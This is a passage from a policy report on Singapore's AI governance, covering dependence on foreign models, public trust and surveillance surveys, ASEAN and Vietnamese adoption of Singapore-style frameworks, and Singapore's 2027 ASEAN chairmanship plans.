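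New governments can also cancel good projects out of spite, and not every audit is fair. Singapore could get some of the benefit of a change of government without the disruption by setting review dates in law, as with the five-year review that the opposition requested for data sharing. The reviewer would need access to the files and a job that did not depend on the ministers under review. A country where parties alternate in power may instead have to put a long-term safeguard into a statute or a contract to stop the next government from abandoning it.

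### Foreign models and cloud services

Singapore depends on foreign companies for much of its AI, as most countries do. Teo argues that owning every layer, from chips to applications, is "neither realistic nor helpful for most countries" (TechNode Global). She would rather countries keep the ability to govern AI, choose their own suppliers and build local expertise.

Singapore has some expertise of its own. SEA-LION, an open-source language model developed there for Southeast Asian languages, had more than 200,000 downloads by June 2026. But several versions of SEA-LION adapt models from Meta, Google or Alibaba, so even a national model can inherit flaws from a foreign one. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer later withdraws it, but the download doesn't give the country the training records it would need to find out why the model misbehaves.

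Singapore's small market limits its power over developers. If a company has a billion users, the country's whole population would make up about 0.6 per cent of them. Banning the product would cost the company little and could hurt Singapore's own businesses more. The European Union has about 450 million people, so a developer has far more reason to meet its demands. Singapore's limited power probably helps explain why IMDA's framework for agents places no duties on the companies that build the models.

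Choosing suppliers freely is also difficult when larger countries care about the choice. Fong writes that Malaysia announced in May 2025 that its national AI system used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That October, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that discourages preferential economic cooperation with countries that threaten essential American interests, and it risks higher tariffs if it breaks those terms. The American government also offers to help write AI rules. At a conference with ASEAN's digital ministers, officials discussed how a programme to export American AI could support members' AI policies, according to VOV World's *US, ASEAN hold first ministry-level conference on AI*.

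Singapore's experience on this point should transfer well to other countries, because few can dictate terms to a leading AI developer. All countries can restrict which records an agent opens, refuse payments above a limit and require test results before a public agency buys a product.

### What residents tell pollsters

High public trust makes it easier to introduce a pervasive system, because people sign up sooner and forgive more mistakes. Edelman (2026), a public relations company, measures trust in government in 28 countries every year. The Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), a Singaporean think tank, asked about both trust and surveillance in a longer survey that formed part of the World Values Survey, an international research project. Ho (2021) reported the results in *High level of confidence in Govt here*.

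| Question | When and how | Result in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you trust the government "to do what is right"? | October to November 2025; 1,200 people online | 76% chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale |
| How much confidence do you have in the government? | November 2019 to March 2020; 2,012 people face to face | 21.1% "a great deal"; 60.4% "quite a lot" |
| Does the government have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas? | Same survey | Close to two-thirds said yes |
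| Does it have the right to monitor all e-mails and other information exchanged online? | Same survey | Slightly more than a quarter said yes |
| Does it have the right to collect information about people living in Singapore without their knowledge? | Same survey | More than three-quarters said no |

The questions are shortened here. Edelman's average across all 28 countries was 53 per cent, and Canada's figure was 52 per cent. The Institute of Policy Studies (IPS) weighted its sample to match adult residents by age, gender and race, according to its *Attitudes towards Institutions, Politics and Policies*. But it interviewed only citizens and permanent residents. This left out non-residents, who make up almost a third of the people living under the cameras and whose right to stay depends on the government.

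The answers about surveillance are more useful than the overall trust figures. Residents largely accepted cameras in public places but objected to the secret collection of information. A police camera on a housing block is visible, but drivers cannot see the police retrieving their vehicle's location from a road-charging unit. Support for the cameras is therefore poor evidence that people accept new uses of data they gave for another purpose. The interviews ended before the TraceTogether disclosure of January 2021, so they do not show what people thought afterwards.

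Attitudes also depend on the purpose of the monitoring. *Singaporeans ready to give up some privacy for safety* (Tay, 2020) reported that in May 2020 just under half of residents accepted having their phone data tracked without consent for contact tracing. Nearly six in ten supported using CCTV to monitor people's movements during the lockdown.

None of these questions mentioned AI agents, and people who trust the government may not trust an agent built abroad. Edelman found that 80 per cent of Singaporeans trusted global companies based in Singapore, but on average only 52 per cent trusted those based in the foreign countries it asked about. It asked about 300 to 375 people in each country that question, so the figures could be off by about seven points. A better survey would ask whether people would let an agent use Singpass for them, and who should pay if it made a mistake.

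### Approval, habit or caution

People who tell a pollster that they trust the government may approve of its work, may rarely have thought about it, or may be wary of saying anything else. The reason matters to a country hoping to copy Singapore, because it can earn approval through good services but should not want its citizens to be wary of answering candidly.

Some of the evidence suggests that Singaporeans do approve of their government. In Edelman's survey, trust in government was only one point lower than a year earlier, even though the share of Singaporeans who expected the next generation to be better off fell by 11 points to 31 per cent. People who were only being polite would probably have given polite answers about the future too. The Ministry of Finance's *Assessment of 11% Decline in Reading on Trust* (2026), a reply to an opposition member, noted that economic conditions and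 current events can influence such sentiment. This is a good reason not to read too much into one year's figures, including the favourable ones.

Habit probably plays a part too. Only 37.2 per cent of those IPS interviewed were interested in politics, among the lowest shares of the societies it compared. Yet TODAY's *Most S'poreans aren't interested in politics* (2021) reported that opinions varied more when researchers asked about specific kinds of surveillance. Growing up with digital government does not guarantee trust. Only 15 per cent of people aged 21 to 35 had "a great deal" of confidence in the government, compared with 28.5 per cent of those over 65.

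Caution is the hardest to measure. Most people IPS interviewed told a stranger, face to face, that the government should not collect information secretly, which suggests they did not feel obliged to agree with the state about everything. But rejecting a general power is safer than admitting distrust of the people in office. Naturalised citizens and permanent residents were about twice as likely as locally born citizens to express "a great deal" of confidence. They may be comparing Singapore with the countries they left, or may feel less secure about criticising it.

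Researchers could estimate the effect of caution on survey answers with a list experiment. They would give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I trust the government with my data". Respondents would report only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.7, the difference of 0.6 would mean that about 60 per cent of people trust the government with their data. If 76 per cent said so when asked directly, caution might explain most of the gap.

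Public approval is probably the largest part of the explanation, though nobody can say by how much. It also depends on trust in the state. People who had confidence in state institutions and thought Singapore free of corruption were more likely to support government surveillance, according to The Business Times' *Singaporeans have high level of confidence in government but politically uninterested* (2021). A country where the police take bribes should not expect as much support for the same cameras, and Singapore could lose some of its own after a serious scandal.

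### What other governments have copied

Singapore's clearest influence is on ASEAN's AI guidance. The *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) cites Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework as an example and uses almost the same four parts and the same three levels of human involvement. It adds seven principles, a template for assessing risk and recommendations for governments. Two of its six case studies come from Singapore's public sector.

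ASEAN (2025) extended the guide to generative AI and included a testing project by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation as one of four case studies. Neighbours may have found Singapore's work useful, but Singapore also had unusual influence over the agenda. It chaired the meeting of digital ministers that endorsed the first guide, and MDDI's *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2025) lists AI governance among the achievements of Singapore's year as chair.

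The ASEAN guide is voluntary, so its effect depends on how closely members follow it when they write their own policies, as the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* points out. Brunei named it as a key source for its own guide in 2025. But Fong found that Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste still had no personal data protection law in early 2026. If a lender in Singapore and one in Cambodia both adopted the guide's advice on human oversight and then misused a borrower's data, the Singaporean borrower could complain to a regulator with the power to fine the lender, while the Cambodian borrower would have no such regulator.

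Vietnam passed an AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026 and draws on the EU's AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells (2026). The law shows that a government can copy another's rules without the institutions behind them. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* argues that Vietnam borrowed the EU's structure and terms but not its system of checks. Companies classify the risk of their own products and notify a ministry, whereas the EU requires outside assessment of many high-risk systems. This lets Vietnamese companies launch products faster, but also lets them understate a risk to avoid stricter rules.

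Vietnam goes further than Singapore in one respect. Its AI ethics framework binds state agencies and providers of public services, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Member States Advance National AI Ethics and Sectoral Guidance* (2026). Whether the framework improves their conduct will depend on who checks that they comply with it.

Financial sandboxes have spread much more widely. The World Bank counted 73 in 57 countries in 2020. Britain's regulator opened its sandbox in the same year as Singapore, so not all of them are copies of Singapore's. The best evidence that sandboxes help firms raise money also comes from Britain. A sandbox needs enforceable rules to relax and officials with time to watch each trial. Without them, a government can call a start-up's exemption a sandbox but learn nothing about whether the product is safe.

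Singapore has also linked AI Verify to standards elsewhere. In 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a "crosswalk", a document that matches each part of AI Verify with the American agency's AI risk management framework. Singapore later produced another for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company that has recorded for AI Verify how its staff can overrule a model can use the first crosswalk to find where that record belongs in the American framework. This saves paperwork but does not show that staff ever overrule the model.

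Adoption abroad is therefore weak evidence that the framework works. Researchers have not measured whether it made AI safer in Singapore, so nobody can yet test whether it has had the same effect in Brunei.

### Singapore's plans as ASEAN chair in 2027

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 under the theme "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships", according to AsiaOne's *Deeper integration, wider partnerships as Singapore takes ASEAN helm in 2027* (2026). Teo has said Singapore will encourage small businesses, workers and governments to use AI, make it easier to move data across borders and align members' approaches to AI governance. Wong has called for wider access to AI tools, a regional network of payment systems and closer cooperation against scams and cyber threats, according to Tham's *Deepen integration to navigate an uncertain world, PM Wong tells ASEAN leaders* (2026).

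The governance toolkits will be hard to apply in small businesses. These make up more than 97 per cent of businesses in Southeast Asia and provide 85 per cent of jobs, and most lack the support they need to grow, according to RSIS (2026). A shop with four employees cannot set up an AI ethics board, so it depends on the supplier to provide an agent that has low spending limits already set and asks before it deletes anything.

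ASEAN might have more influence over suppliers than Singapore alone, because its members have nearly 700 million people. But it has no parliament that can pass binding laws (Trajano, 2025), so each government has to agree to any common rule. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan argued in October 2026 that such agreements are still possible, citing the UN treaty on the high seas, which countries adopted in 2023 after negotiations led by a Singaporean diplomat (Devaraj, *S’pore to deepen integration, widen external ties as ASEAN chair in 2027*, 2026). He said international rules could provide "good brakes" for AI. At the same event he warned of the risks of increasingly autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships*, 2026). Yet when the moderator asked what would make Singapore's 2027 ASEAN chairmanship a success, he talked about economic growth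 and integration.

ASEAN already has one binding agreement to build on, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which its members signed on 14 November 2026. It sets common rules on data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and takes effect 180 days after signing, in May 2027. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that early projects could include digital identities for businesses, which would help a company check who it is trading with. Members that are ready can start a project without waiting for the rest. This should bring results sooner, but the countries without data protection laws may well join last, and their residents have the least protection if an AI system misuses their data.
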